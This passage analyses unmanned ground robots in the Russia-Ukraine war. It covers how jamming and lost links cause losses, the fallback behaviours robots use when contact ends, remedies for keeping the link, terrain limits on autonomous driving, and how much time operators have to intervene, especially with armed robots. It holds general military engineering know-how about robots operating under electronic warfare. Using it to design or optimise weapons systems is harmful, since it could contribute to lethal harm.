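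Russian forces may have the same problem. The Insider cites Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that Russian robots carry jammers ahead of the troops. The jammers' antennas point backwards to jam Ukrainian drones that have already flown past. The jamming would also reach any Russian robot in that area on the same frequencies.

### How many losses begin with a lost link

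There are no good public figures on how often ground robots lose contact or what share of losses results from it. The closest is a remark by Eugene in Small Wars Journal that his company had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through operator error and one to an FPV drone. Even with no losses attributed to link failure in 60 missions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 20. The operator's error may also have started with a poor video picture.

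Other units lose robots far more often. Near Pokrovsk, a supply robot survived an average of two sorties, according to The Insider, compared with one loss per 30 sorties for Eugene's company. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, and who blamed Russian drones and rough terrain. Bidochko reports that a brigade working with the manufacturer Tencore was losing two to five robots a day in late 2025. None of these sources reports how often a lost link was the cause.

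Mechanical trouble is common. A commander quoted by Euromaidan Press describes overheating electronics, weak components and heavy black soil that clogs the running gear after rain. In Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade mention dead batteries and mud. Eugene adds that power lines in abandoned villages tangle in the tracks.

Rivero says that Russian drones destroy most of the Ukrainian robots that are lost. That is probably true, but jamming may have stopped some of those robots first. If a jammer cuts the link, the robot stops on an open road and an FPV drone finds and destroys it twenty minutes later, the loss will most likely be recorded as a drone strike.

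Counts based on photos and videos have a similar bias, because attacking drones record their hits but nobody films a robot that has lost its link in a hollow. The Insider cites two such counts, by the websites Oryx and Válka.online, which had found 207 Ukrainian and 71 Russian robots knocked out by 1 April 2026. A single brigade losing two to five robots a day would lose 207 in six weeks to three and a half months, so the counts must miss most losses. To learn how many losses failed links cause, units would have to record the state of the link in the minutes before each loss. If any do, they have not published the results.

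### Four responses to a lost link

According to Beskrestnov, in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, a robot that loses its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. Designers can guard against the uncontrolled state with a timer that cuts the motors when no valid command has arrived for a set period. At 10 km/h, a one-second limit lets the robot roll 2.8 metres, but a much shorter limit would make it halt at every brief loss of signal. Once the timer runs out, the software can hold the robot in place, drive it back along its path, continue the route or, on an armed robot, keep engaging targets.

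Stopping keeps most of the crew's choices open, and a ground robot can do it far better than an aircraft. A small quadcopter that loses contact can hover, but that usually drains its battery in well under an hour. If it lands, the link gets worse because its antenna is on the ground. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover. A parked ground robot uses little power. The Plyushch, a Ukrainian reconnaissance robot, can sit in ambush for four days, according to The Insider. While a robot is parked, its crew can move a relay, change a frequency, send another machine or wait for the jamming to end.

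The robot is exposed all that time, and losing its video link can leave it in a crater or on an open road. Turner (2026), in *Tactical Communication Survivability in the Hyper-Lethal Battlespace*, writes that an enemy in this war can strike as little as three minutes after detecting a target. A robot moving at 10 km/h would travel 500 metres in that time, while a stopped one would still be where it was detected.

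A stop can also put people in danger. When a robot of the 33rd Brigade gets stuck or runs out of power, soldiers walk several kilometres under the threat of FPV drones to recover it, and a crew might do the same for one that had lost its link. The 93rd Mechanized Brigade, like the 92nd, has fitted some ground robots with towing gear to avoid this. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) gives a very good example of what Perrow describes as a substitute that no designer provided, reporting that two locals on bicycles stopped and hauled the robot out with a rope.

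When the cargo can wait, a robot that stops after losing its link keeps the coupling loose. The coupling tightens if the robot is carrying a casualty or if other missions need the same road. Eugene's sector had only two viable roads, so a robot stopped on one of them could get in the way of every later run.

A robot that stops in a radio shadow may stay cut off until someone moves a relay. Reversing along its recorded path can restore contact, because the link was working a short way back and the robot has just crossed that ground safely. If GPS is jammed, it may have to measure distance by counting the turns of its tracks, which slip in mud. A short retreat is therefore much easier than a long one, since an error of 5 percent comes to 2.5 metres after 50 metres but 100 metres after two kilometres.

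The benefit of retracing also depends on which way the robot was going. On the outward leg, retracing takes it towards the operator and usually towards a stronger signal. On the way home, it takes the robot back to the front, possibly with a wounded soldier on the stretcher. A command to return to base avoids this, but on the homeward leg it means continuing along the route. Retracing suits the outward leg of a supply run, where it causes some delay but the crew can still send the robot forward again or choose another road.

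A robot that continues its route after losing its link will leave the jammed area if that area ends ahead. Manufacturers have begun to offer this. InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026) describes a Tencore module, the AI KIT, that lets a robot carry on or return to base when jamming or terrain cuts the link. Most robots at the front still can't do either. Bidochko cites the head of Ark Robotics, who estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

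A robot that keeps driving after its link fails takes 12 minutes to cross two kilometres of jamming at 10 km/h. During that time, nobody can steer it away from a newly laid mine or stop it before it runs over a soldier lying on the track. But it is harder to hit than a parked robot, and the delivery may arrive on time. Continuing therefore loosens the coupling between the robot and the soldiers waiting for supplies, but tightens the coupling between operator and robot, because nobody can correct a driving error.

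An armed robot could also keep selecting and attacking targets after losing its link. If a supply robot drives on alone, the worst result is usually a lost machine or cargo, but a wrong shot may kill someone. With the link down, nobody can stop the robot from firing when a supposed enemy turns out to be a civilian, a friendly soldier or someone trying to surrender. The decision to fire can't wait for contact to return, and nobody can take the operator's place. The opposing force may also shoot back, spreading the failure beyond the robot. Continuing to attack is therefore the most tightly coupled of the four responses. Designers can separate firing from driving, for example by locking the weapon whenever contact ends while letting the robot continue home.

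### The argument from jamming to unsupervised weapons

The expectation that jamming will push armies towards autonomy comes mainly from the air war. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, writes that drones with artificial intelligence could let both sides bypass jamming and rely less on human operators. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of aerial drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Applied to ground robots, the argument needs four premises:

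1. Lost links cost many robots.
2. No cheaper remedy keeps the link.
3. Robots can drive themselves well enough to manage without it.
4. Units that accept machine driving will come to accept machine firing.

The evidence on links is relevant to the first two. The next section covers whether robots drive well enough on broken ground, and a later section on armed robots covers whether autonomous firing follows from autonomous driving.

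The figures for aerial drones do not apply directly to ground robots. An FPV drone can't stop and wait, and it often loses its signal in the final descent, when a few seconds of machine guidance can save the attack. A ground robot can stop, and its missions last hours. CSIS also attributes part of the improvement to operators needing less skill, which is unrelated to jamming.

Lost links delay ground robots and cause missions to fail, but the number of robots lost this way is unknown. Beskrestnov calls communication the most important and most difficult issue for ground robots. Eugene expected 95 in 100 missions like the Starlink-only evacuation to fail, while his own company, which uses several links, lost two robots in 60 missions. The comparison is rough, because the first number is a guess about one terrible route and a failed mission need not mean a lost robot. Still, it suggests that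 a bad link greatly raises the risk of failure or loss, and that a unit can do a lot to reduce that risk without giving up control.

Driving software could spread even if units lose few robots to failed links. Bidochko notes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. A unit short of people would therefore gain from software that lets one person supervise several robots.

### What it costs to keep the link

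The price of a remedy matters because robots are fairly cheap. Eugene says one costs about $10,000, so a remedy that costs $1,000 per robot covers its price in saved equipment if it saves one robot in ten. The same calculation applies to a module that drives the robot without a link. Nobody can work out which is the better buy without figures on losses, but the costs and limits of each remedy are partly known.

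Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it suits one-way trips best. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, said in Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025) that when one or more robots go back and forth along a route, their cables can catch on each other or on objects on the ground. Developers therefore intended the fibre versions mainly for robots that carry explosives to a target, and for other high-risk combat missions. This weakens the argument for unsupervised weapons, because the cable works best on some of the missions where a person's control matters most.

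A relay brings a transmitter closer to the robot. In the earlier example, the jamming was ten times as strong as commands from five kilometres away. A one-watt relay one kilometre from the robot delivers 25 times as much power, so the commands arrive 2.5 times as strong as the jamming. The need for relays is growing. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, according to Bidochko, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the kill zone. At 20 kilometres, a signal arrives with a sixteenth of the power it would have at five. *Development of unmanned ground vehicles hampered by communications* summarises Beskrestnov as saying that long range and resistance to jamming are hard to combine. A relay also requires an extra aircraft or robot and its crew, and losing it can cut off every machine behind it.

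Changing frequencies needs less equipment but a lot of skill. A jammer covering 100 megahertz to catch a signal 10 megahertz wide puts only a tenth of its power on that signal. The brigade workshops that Rivero describes respond to new Russian jamming by changing frequencies and software in real time. In Euromaidan Press' *From trenches to dugouts, Ukraine’s advanced UGVs execute missions*, an engineer, Oleksandr, says that conditions on the ground force his unit to convert all its drones to digital control. Such work has to continue as long as Russian forces adapt. *Operational and Tactical Level Observations from Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025), by NATO's lessons-learned centre, JALLC, found that Russian electronic warfare improved significantly during 2025.

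Satellite links have drawbacks besides limited bandwidth. Turner puts Ukraine's losses at 300 terminals a month across all uses. Users also depend on the supplier. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that in October 2026 SpaceX restricted Ukraine's accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, without warning and at the request of the White House. Connections began to drop when terminals moved above a certain speed. Militarnyi and Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) disagree about the sequence of limits, but the lowest that either gives is 60 km/h, at least four times the speed of a typical ground robot. The restriction therefore did not affect ground robots, though a different one might.

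The crudest remedy for a lost link is to send the operator along with the robot, as some Russian units do now that they lack Starlink. Euromaidan Press quotes the commander of Signum, a Ukrainian unit, calling this "very useful for us".

There is good evidence that no remedy keeps the link everywhere and that a robot on a 20-kilometre route will sometimes be out of contact. That is a good reason to want software that can back the robot out of a gap or drive it through, but not to let the robot fire while it is there. The stronger claim that no cheaper remedy keeps the link is often false for a robot that makes one attack at the end of a cable, and doubtful for a supply robot with several links and a relay nearby.

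## Broken ground and driving without an operator

Software that takes over when the control link fails has to handle whatever ground the robot is on. The link often fails in hollows, woods and ruins, which are also hard to drive through. Tencore's tracked TerMIT is only 1.44 metres long and 1.24 metres wide, according to ITC.ua, and carries up to 300 kg. Ruts and debris that a truck would roll over can stop a robot that small.

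### What stops a small vehicle

A track moves a robot by pushing backwards against the soil, and soil can take only so much push before it shears. Engineers estimate the limit as

F = Ac + W tan φ

Here A is the area of track on the ground, c is the soil's stickiness (cohesion), W is the robot's weight and φ is the angle that describes friction between soil grains. On dry sand c is close to zero, so a heavier vehicle grips better. In waterlogged clay φ is close to zero, so the second term almost disappears. Extra load then adds almost no grip, but it makes the robot sink deeper and makes it harder to push uphill.

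Suppose an empty robot weighs 300 kg and has 0.4 square metres of track on soft clay with a cohesion of 5 kilopascals, so it can push with at most 2,000 newtons. If the drag from the mud equals 15 percent of its weight, it can climb a slope of about 32 degrees. Carrying a 100 kg casualty lowers the limit to 21 degrees, and carrying 300 kg of ammunition lowers it to 11 degrees.

A supply robot is heaviest when it crosses the mud on the way out and lighter on the way back. An evacuation robot goes out empty, so it can cross a muddy bank easily and then fail to get back over it with a wounded soldier. This makes retracing a recorded path less safe for an evacuation than the successful outward trip suggests.

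Manufacturers offer different machines for different ground. According to InternetUA, Tencore's range includes the MAT1LDA, for heavy soil and water crossings, and the TOR, whose armoured wheels keep rolling after a puncture. A crew that knows the conditions before it sets off can choose a suitable machine, but it can't swap machines halfway.

Whether a robot can drive straight over a crater depends mainly on the crater's size. A tracked vehicle with its weight in the middle starts to tip into a gap wider than half the length of track on the ground, which for a TerMIT is about 70 centimetres at most. A heavy artillery shell commonly leaves a hole several metres across, so the robot has to go around it or down into it. On the side of the crater, the robot rolls over if the tangent of the slope angle exceeds half the robot's width divided by the height of its centre of gravity. For a TerMIT,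 the limit is about 51 degrees with the centre of gravity at half a metre, and about 35 degrees if a tall load raises it to 90 centimetres. A bump can tip the robot on a gentler slope.

Snow and vegetation cause trouble mostly by hiding the ground. Snow fills ruts and covers the edges of a road. Tall grass can register as a wall on a laser sensor, even though the robot's tracks would flatten it, and it can also hide a ditch. Rubble can lift one track off the ground or force it off its wheels.

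Both armies hang nets over supply roads to catch FPV drones. An intact net protects a robot but leaves it less room to turn. Torn nets and fallen power lines on the road can get wound into its tracks. The pressure fuse of an anti-tank mine generally needs a load of well over 100 kg, so an empty robot may pass over a mine that a loaded one would set off. A small anti-personnel mine may still break a track.

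### Why flying is easier for a machine

An aircraft above the treetops has almost nothing around it to hit, so a small error in its course rarely matters. A ground robot has to classify each patch of ground ahead as passable or not. It can get stuck if it mistakes impassable ground for passable, while the opposite mistake leads to a detour.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long route. Suppose the software makes one such judgement every two metres, or 10,000 in 20 kilometres. If one judgement in 10,000 is a serious mistake, the robot finishes only 37 percent of its trips. To finish 90 percent, it can make no more than about one serious mistake in 95,000 judgements. This exaggerates the difficulty, since most of a road is easy. But if a route had ten hard places and the robot had a 5 percent chance of getting stuck at each, it would still fail on about four trips in ten.

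Hazards are also harder to judge at a distance. *RoadRunner* (2024) compared an older system, X-Racer, with a learned model that made better use of three forward-facing cameras. Averaged over the map, the learned model's squared error was about half as large, and it identified hazards better beyond 25 metres. Close to the vehicle, X-Racer was correct about every hazard it reported. That result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the researchers point out, X-Racer's estimates at close range nearly matched the reference answers.

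A vehicle at 36 km/h covers 25 metres in 2.5 seconds, while a robot at 10 km/h takes 9 seconds. Low speed therefore gives software, like a remote driver, more time to scan the ground again. It does not help with hazards that cameras cannot detect. A laser measures the surface of a puddle or a field, but the strength of the soil underneath is unclear until the tracks begin to slip.

### What off-road tests have measured

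DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its RACER programme to develop vehicles that drive themselves fast off-road, and X-Racer came out of that work. Research on such vehicles often counts interventions. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) defines an intervention as a safety operator having to stop or steer the vehicle by hand because the software made a poor or dangerous decision. Seven of its results on a complex course show one intervention or none. The vehicle normally drove at 25 to 36 km/h, but the researchers put the safe speed across ditches at about 4 to 11 km/h. Ukrainian robots usually drive at 10 km/h, which is near the top of that slower range.

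Smaller machines have reached similar speeds in newer work. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself at 6 to 10 metres a second over dirt, roots and ruts, with all the computing on board. Above about 10 metres a second, movement smears the sensor data and the sensors' range is too short for the truck to react in time. Neither limit should affect a robot moving at a third of that speed.

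*Demonstrating HOUND* (2023) describes tests of a small research car at speeds closer to those at the front. The car covered 50 kilometres off road at an average of just under 8 km/h, with no repairs between runs. Because the test combined manual and autonomous driving, it is better evidence of the car's durability and rollover protection than of how far the software could drive alone.

A good map makes driving without an operator much easier. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size off-road vehicle drove itself at 18 km/h without using a camera or laser. The researchers had given it a 3D reconstruction of the terrain and obstacles, and a corrected satellite receiver located it to within about 4 centimetres. A unit at the front can make such a map, but jamming often blocks satellite positioning.

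The US Army has tested larger vehicles in the field. *U.S. Army tests innovative autonomous tactical vehicle prototype* (Ostendorf, 2025) describes supply runs for mortar units in Georgia in July 2025 with the ULTRA, made by the Seattle company Overland AI. The vehicle can carry about 450 kg and reach 56 km/h, and it changed course when its sensors detected a change in the terrain. In spring 2026, two ULTRAs took part in an exercise in the Moroccan desert. According to the company, they crossed earth banks, anti-vehicle ditches and minefields (Military Aerospace, *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*).

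Neither report gives the distance driven or the number of interventions, so the number of interventions per kilometre can't be calculated. The ULTRA also weighs about 1.6 tonnes and has a 114-horsepower engine, and desert ground has little of the mud and undergrowth that stop a TerMIT. Jamming cuts the connection that, according to Ostendorf, soldiers needed for complete oversight of the vehicle in Georgia.

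### Following a route scanned in advance

Lava, an unmanned systems regiment in the National Guard's Khartiia corps, carried out the best-documented autonomous run in Ukraine, in the Kharkiv sector. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), which relies on the unit's own figures, reports that a supply robot drove itself for 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route and an operator steered it for the other 1.4 kilometres. The "almost 20 kilometers with no one steering" in Mukhina's headline was therefore about 18.6 kilometres.

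24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026) explains that a different robot first mapped the route with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. Software combines many of these measurements into a 3D model of the ground and the objects on it.

Someone presumably has to drive the mapping robot, so the first trip along any route still needs a working link and exposes a machine to attack. InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which summarises an interview with Andrii Kopach, commander of Lava's ground-robot battalion, says that robots on active parts of the front usually last three or four missions. If mapping is as dangerous as a delivery, each mapping trip has a 25 to 33 percent chance of losing the robot. That risk is acceptable for a map that serves twenty deliveries, but high for one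 that shelling makes obsolete the next day.

The robot then has to find its own position on the map. Farsight Vision, a Ukrainian-Estonian company that supplied technology for the run, sells a module that does this without GPS, according to Militarnyi's *Farsight Vision Presents Navigation Module for UGVs That Operates Without GPS* (2026). Sudolsky (2026), in *Farsight Vision unveils navigation module for UGVs*, adds that it includes a laser sensor. The usual method with such a sensor is to slide and turn the current scan until it fits the map as closely as possible. In symbols, the software looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

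Σ |mᵢ − (Rpᵢ + t)|²

where each pᵢ is a point in the new scan and mᵢ is the matching point on the map. The best R and t give the robot's heading and position.

Each good match between scan and map gives the robot a fresh position estimate, so errors don't build up with distance as they do when a robot counts track turns. But a match needs distinctive surroundings. Beside a long, even row of trees, the scan may fit the map almost as well ten metres further on, and in an open field there may be little to match. Snow, falling leaves and shellfire also change the ground, making it less like the map.

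A robot can stay on its planned line by steering towards a point a short way ahead on that line. A common rule sets the curvature of the turn at 2y/L², where L is the distance to the point and y is how far it lies to one side. If the point is three metres away and half a metre to the right, the robot turns right on a circle with a radius of nine metres. It repeats the calculation many times a second, so it can correct for slipping tracks. All of this runs on the robot, which avoids the delays of a radio link.

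Lava's robot also used cameras to recognise the road, its edges and any obstacles, and chose its own way around the obstacles. The operator could change the route or set speeds for particular sections. This division of work is common. Czech Technical University's *System for localization and navigation of autonomous robots* describes patrol robots at industrial sites that take their route from a map prepared in advance and keep updating a 3D model of the area around them. Such a robot can avoid a new crater that isn't on the map if it can detect the crater and has room to pass.

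InternetUA reports that the operator took over where the vegetation became dense. Leaves and branches probably looked to the robot like a barrier in every direction, while a person could judge which would bend. If the operator drove the 1.4 kilometres in a single stretch, the run needed only one takeover in 20 kilometres, which is a very good rate. But at 10 km/h that takeover would have lasted more than eight minutes, and it required a working video link in thick growth.

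Kopach estimates that the software can handle on average 20 to 30 percent of typical routes on its own, because of difficult terrain and barriers. It isn't clear whether he means a share of the distance or a share of the routes, but either way the 93 percent came from an unusually favourable road.

### What AI KIT does when contact ends

Tencore's AI KIT, a module for its TerMIT robots, works without a laser map. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) gives the maker's description. Off road, the system looks for a route or for tracks left by other vehicles. It estimates whether the way ahead is passable, and a preset algorithm determines whether the robot goes on and what it does if it can't. It assesses obstacles by size and general nature without identifying them, so it treats a fallen tree and a wrecked car the same way. At night and in bad weather it uses a thermal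 camera.

Following old tracks makes sense because the soil there has already held another vehicle. But it also leads the robot along ruts that get deeper with each vehicle, on a route that Russian drones may be watching. Judging obstacles by size saves computing but can miss mines, which are small and hardly look like obstacles when half-buried.

Tencore's account of what its robots do after losing their link has changed over five months. At launch in July 2026, the company said that a TerMIT that loses its connection completely turns 180 degrees and retraces its path. By October it was offering a choice between continuing and returning. On 11 November its chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, told Militarnyi that users mainly relied on the AI KIT module to continue a mission after losing both signal and position (*TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs*, 2026).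 Three weeks later the company said it was still working on robots that keep moving without an operator, communications or GPS, and that most missions customers had requested needed this.

These statements are consistent if the module now handles a retreat or a short preset manoeuvre but not open-ended driving without position data. The more modest account deserves more weight because a manufacturer has little reason to understate what its product can do.

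There is little evidence from combat. In late August 2026 the 429th Achilles Brigade used TerMITs with AI KIT on an operation that lasted 17 hours. Tencore calls it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots, although Katola notes that the company had said only "maybe" about its first mission in November. Tencore's account doesn't give the distance, the number of interventions or how long the robots were out of contact. It is hard to judge the operation from its duration alone. At 10 km/h a robot would cover 170 kilometres in 17 hours, so the robots must have spent much of the time waiting or moving slowly. At the pace of the Pokrovsk evacuation, about 24 kilometres in 12 hours, they would have covered 34 kilometres.

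### Did the module save 30 percent of the robots?

Tencore had delivered more than 20 kits by November and had scheduled another 210. Vasylichenko also said the commander of an unmanned systems regiment had told him in an audio message that the module had helped save more than 30 percent of the robots, according to the commander's statistics.

That could mean losses per mission fell by 30 percent, or that 30 percent of the robots that lost contact came back. The second would be a much smaller achievement if drones cause most losses. Some of those robots might also have regained contact without the module, as the Bizon did near Pokrovsk.

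A proper test would compare missions with and without AI KIT in the same unit, over the same weeks and on the same routes, and count every loss. Comparing different units would not show the module's effect, because their ordinary losses differ so widely. Ideally, the unit would assign the module to robots at random. Otherwise, crews may put it on their best machines or save it for the worst roads.

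The test would also need many missions. Suppose a unit normally loses a robot on 30 percent of missions and the module reduces that to 21 percent. The unit would need roughly 370 missions with the module and 370 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At a loss rate of 21 percent, a robot lasts just under five missions on average, so 20 kits would last about 95 missions in total if each kit were lost with its robot. The next 210 kits could last about 1,000 missions, which would be enough for the test if units keep the records.

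Another problem is that the figures will mostly leave out units that found the module useless. Tencore gave the first ten kits free to units willing to try them, and the new batch is going to previous users and those who recommended the module to others.

### Can robots manage without a link?

The third premise of the argument from jamming was that robots can drive themselves well enough to operate without a link. How well they need to drive depends on how long the link is down.

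Lava's route allows a rough estimate. If jamming had cut the link for two kilometres at a random place on the route, and the operator's 1.4 kilometres was one continuous stretch, the gap would have touched that stretch about 19 percent of the time. The robot would have got through alone about four times in five. Now suppose the software can handle only one continuous five-kilometre stretch of a typical 20-kilometre route, which fits Kopach's estimate if he meant distance. A two-kilometre gap would then fall entirely within that stretch only one time in six.

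The real odds are probably worse, because these calculations treat lost links and hard driving as unrelated. TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics*, a profile of a start-up that sells navigation software, says that connection failures often cause robots to be lost in tree lines and urban ruins. The company has an interest in saying so, but the two problems do share physical causes. Trees weaken the signal and make camera images harder to interpret, and a hollow that cuts off the radio also collects mud.

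However, the software only has to drive better than a driver whose picture has frozen, not as well as a good driver with a clear one. If it reaches a place it can't handle, it can often still stop or turn back. The robot is then no worse off than if it had halted at once, unless it is now somewhere harder to reach.

The premise is therefore true for short gaps on ground that the robot has recently crossed or another machine has mapped, but still false for most complete routes. This could change quickly, because both Ukrainian systems had their first reported combat missions only in the second half of 2026.

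Better driving software can keep a person in control for longer under jamming. Kopach describes the operator's new role as that of a dispatcher, who watches several robots and steps in when one needs help. A dispatcher can work with an occasional still picture and a few short commands, which get through jamming that would ruin live video. The software also frees the operator to look out for FPV drones, mines and ambushes, which Kopach gives as one purpose of the system.

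### Terrain as a buffer and a barrier

Difficult ground limits how far a robot can drive with no one in control. It will soon hit a ditch, a tree or deep mud, whereas an aircraft with no one in control can fly for kilometres. Perrow treats unplanned buffers like these as a mark of loose coupling. The obstacles protect people and equipment elsewhere, but they don't protect a casualty on board or stop bullets from an armed robot.

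The same ground also blocks the radio and the driver's view, which delays the correction of a failure. When a supply delivery can wait, containing the failure matters more than correcting it quickly, because an uncorrected mistake usually means losing only one machine. The delay matters more during an evacuation. Containment also fails where broken ground leaves only one or two usable roads, as in Eugene's sector, because a stuck robot can block them.

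Perrow also counts a fixed order of steps, or "invariant sequence", as a sign of tight coupling. Prepared routes fix part of the order, because mapping has to come before driving by map. The drive itself is more flexible, since Lava's robot could go around an obstacle and its operator could change the route or take the controls.

Most of that flexibility depends on the link. If the link fails and the unit has mapped only one road, the robot can make small detours, but it has to follow the mapped points in order, forwards or backwards, and can't switch to another road when a crater blocks the first. The same is true of a TerMIT retracing its path. The unit can provide an alternative by mapping a second road in advance, which takes another dangerous trip, but under Perrow's tests that road is a substitute someone had to design. A driver with working video can try a farm track that nobody planned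 to use.

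## How much time an operator has to step in

A spare road and a working link help only if the driver still has time to use them. Ground robots may leave less time than "slow tempo" suggests, because the term covers four different things: how fast the vehicle drives, how long the mission lasts, how quickly a threat arrives and how quickly an onboard weapon does harm.

### Four speeds

Most ground robots drive at 10 to 15 km/h, though some can go much faster. Kuzio gives a top speed of 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) for the Murakha-Mini, a Ukrainian cargo robot. Units tend to want faster robots than the state orders. Mykola Zinkevych, known as Makar, commands NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's strike-robot unit. In an interview with Liuksikov (2025), *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, he used illustrative figures to describe this gap, with a unit asking for 15 to 20 km/h when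 the official specification is 7 km/h.

Missions last hours or longer. The Lowy Institute cites a soldier whose unit sent one TerMIT on 18 supply sorties in a month. The robot spent 88.5 hours on the move, or just under five hours per sortie. Another robot, armed with a heavy machine gun, defended a single position for 45 days in 2025.

A loaded FPV drone flies at very roughly 100 km/h, about ten times the speed of the robot it is chasing. The danger varies with distance from the front. RUSI describes a contested zone usually 15 kilometres across, with a further belt of about 30 kilometres from which drones and artillery can strike into it. Most FPV kills happen within three kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions, on either side. A robot at 10 km/h needs 18 minutes to cover the last three kilometres to such a position, and another 18 to get out.

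Drones also reach well beyond that belt. ISW's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* describes Russian drones threatening a supply highway that runs 25 to 54 kilometres from the front. A robot can therefore be in danger before it sets off. In Indyukhova (2026), *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, soldiers near Kupyansk hurry to load their robots at midnight because Russian combat drones are circling five kilometres away. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover that distance in three minutes.

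The Browning M2, the machine gun on the robot that held its position for 45 days, fires roughly 450 to 600 rounds a minute, or 8 to 10 a second. Its bullets take about a third of a second to travel 300 metres.

### Comparing the time available with the time needed

Intervention time is the time between the first sign of a failure and the moment its effect can no longer be undone. Whether it is long enough depends on how long the operator's response takes, so the useful quantity is a ratio:

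R = T / (n + d + s + e)

Here T is the intervention time, n is the time to notice the problem, d the time to decide what to do, s the time to send the command and e the time for it to take effect. Video delay counts towards n and command delay towards s. A person can still change the outcome if R is above one and some available action would help. If R is below one, even the right decision takes effect too late.

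The three cases below rest on assumed times, chosen to be plausible.

| Case | Time available | Notice | Decide | Send | Take effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply robot stuck in mud | 6 hours | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Under a second | 105 minutes | 3 |
| Robot spotted by an FPV drone 3 km away | 108 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second | 30 seconds | 1.8 |
| Armed robot about to fire at the wrong person | 1.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.6 |

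In the mud case, the soldiers can wait for their supplies and dawn is six hours away. The crew sends a second robot to tow out the first. A ratio of three means there is time for three tow attempts. Simpler remedies, such as rocking the robot back and forth, take a few minutes each, so the crew can try many of them first. Help may also come from someone the crew didn't expect. NV's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026) describes a local resident who cleared obstacles out of a National Guard robot's way during a combat mission.

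In the FPV case, a drone at 100 km/h covers the three kilometres in 108 seconds. Noticing, deciding and sending take 31 of those seconds, so a robot driving at 6 km/h can only reach cover within about 130 metres. At 12 km/h the limit would be about 260 metres. The table assumes that cover is only 50 metres away. Reaching it doesn't guarantee survival, because the drone's pilot may have watched the robot go in.

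An operator's time to step in depends heavily on early warning. According to RUSI, Ukrainian units detect approaching drones by their radio emissions and with networks of acoustic sensors, and sometimes intercept a drone's video, which reveals what it is about to attack. If the first sign is the drone itself, 500 metres away, the operator and robot have 18 seconds to respond. Even if the operator notices the drone instantly, deciding and sending a command take 11 seconds, and the robot can drive only 12 metres in the remaining seven.

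Some drones give almost no warning. A drone pilot interviewed in Kyiv Post's *Smarter, More Advanced, More Modern* says that fibre-optic drones can land, wait in a low-power mode and take off again when a target passes. Radio-controlled drones are bad at this because their signal is weak near the ground, as it is for ground robots. If a fibre-optic drone is waiting 100 metres from the road and needs six seconds to take off and strike, the ratio is below one even for an operator who notices it immediately. The cable also carries the video, so there is no radio video feed to intercept.

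The armed robot in the table selects its own targets. Its software mistakes someone 300 metres away for an enemy, and the gun fires 1.5 seconds after it starts to turn. An attentive operator who reacts well gets a stop command to the gun 2.6 seconds after it starts to turn, when it has already fired about nine rounds. With a two-second video delay, the ratio falls to 0.3 and the gun fires about 26 rounds. If the software needed the operator's approval to fire, T would be as long as the operator wanted, but the person might get away or shoot first.

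Losing the link adds the length of the outage to the time the operator needs. One hour of jamming would reduce the ratio in the mud case from 3 to 2, so the crew could still recover the robot before dawn. One minute of jamming would reduce the ratio in the FPV case from 1.8 to 0.9. For the armed robot, the ratio was too low even with a perfect link. Jamming therefore removes the operator's chance to step in mainly when the margin was already small.

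### A slow vehicle inside a fast system

The robot's speed only partly determines how much time an operator has to step in. In the FPV case, it determines how far the robot gets, but the drone's speed determines how long the operator has. In the armed case, the robot's speed doesn't matter, because the gun is just as fast when the robot is parked. A slow robot can therefore be part of a fast system, and its coupling can change from loose to tight without any change in its speed.

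The 45-day defence is the clearest example. The robot had little need to drive anywhere, and its operator could rely on drones overhead to spot approaching Russian soldiers. But even in a defence this long, the operator may have only a few seconds to decide correctly whether to fire. Long quiet periods can also make the operator slower to notice a threat, which lowers the ratio when a quick decision is needed.

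Böhm and colleagues, comparing robots in Syria, Gaza and Ukraine, similarly distinguish tasks that allow a slow tempo and careful preparation, such as mine clearance, from tasks that need rapid decisions in contact with the enemy. They conclude that robots are currently better suited to the slower work. The distinction is useful but a little too simple, because a supply run can change from one kind of task to the other as soon as a drone appears.

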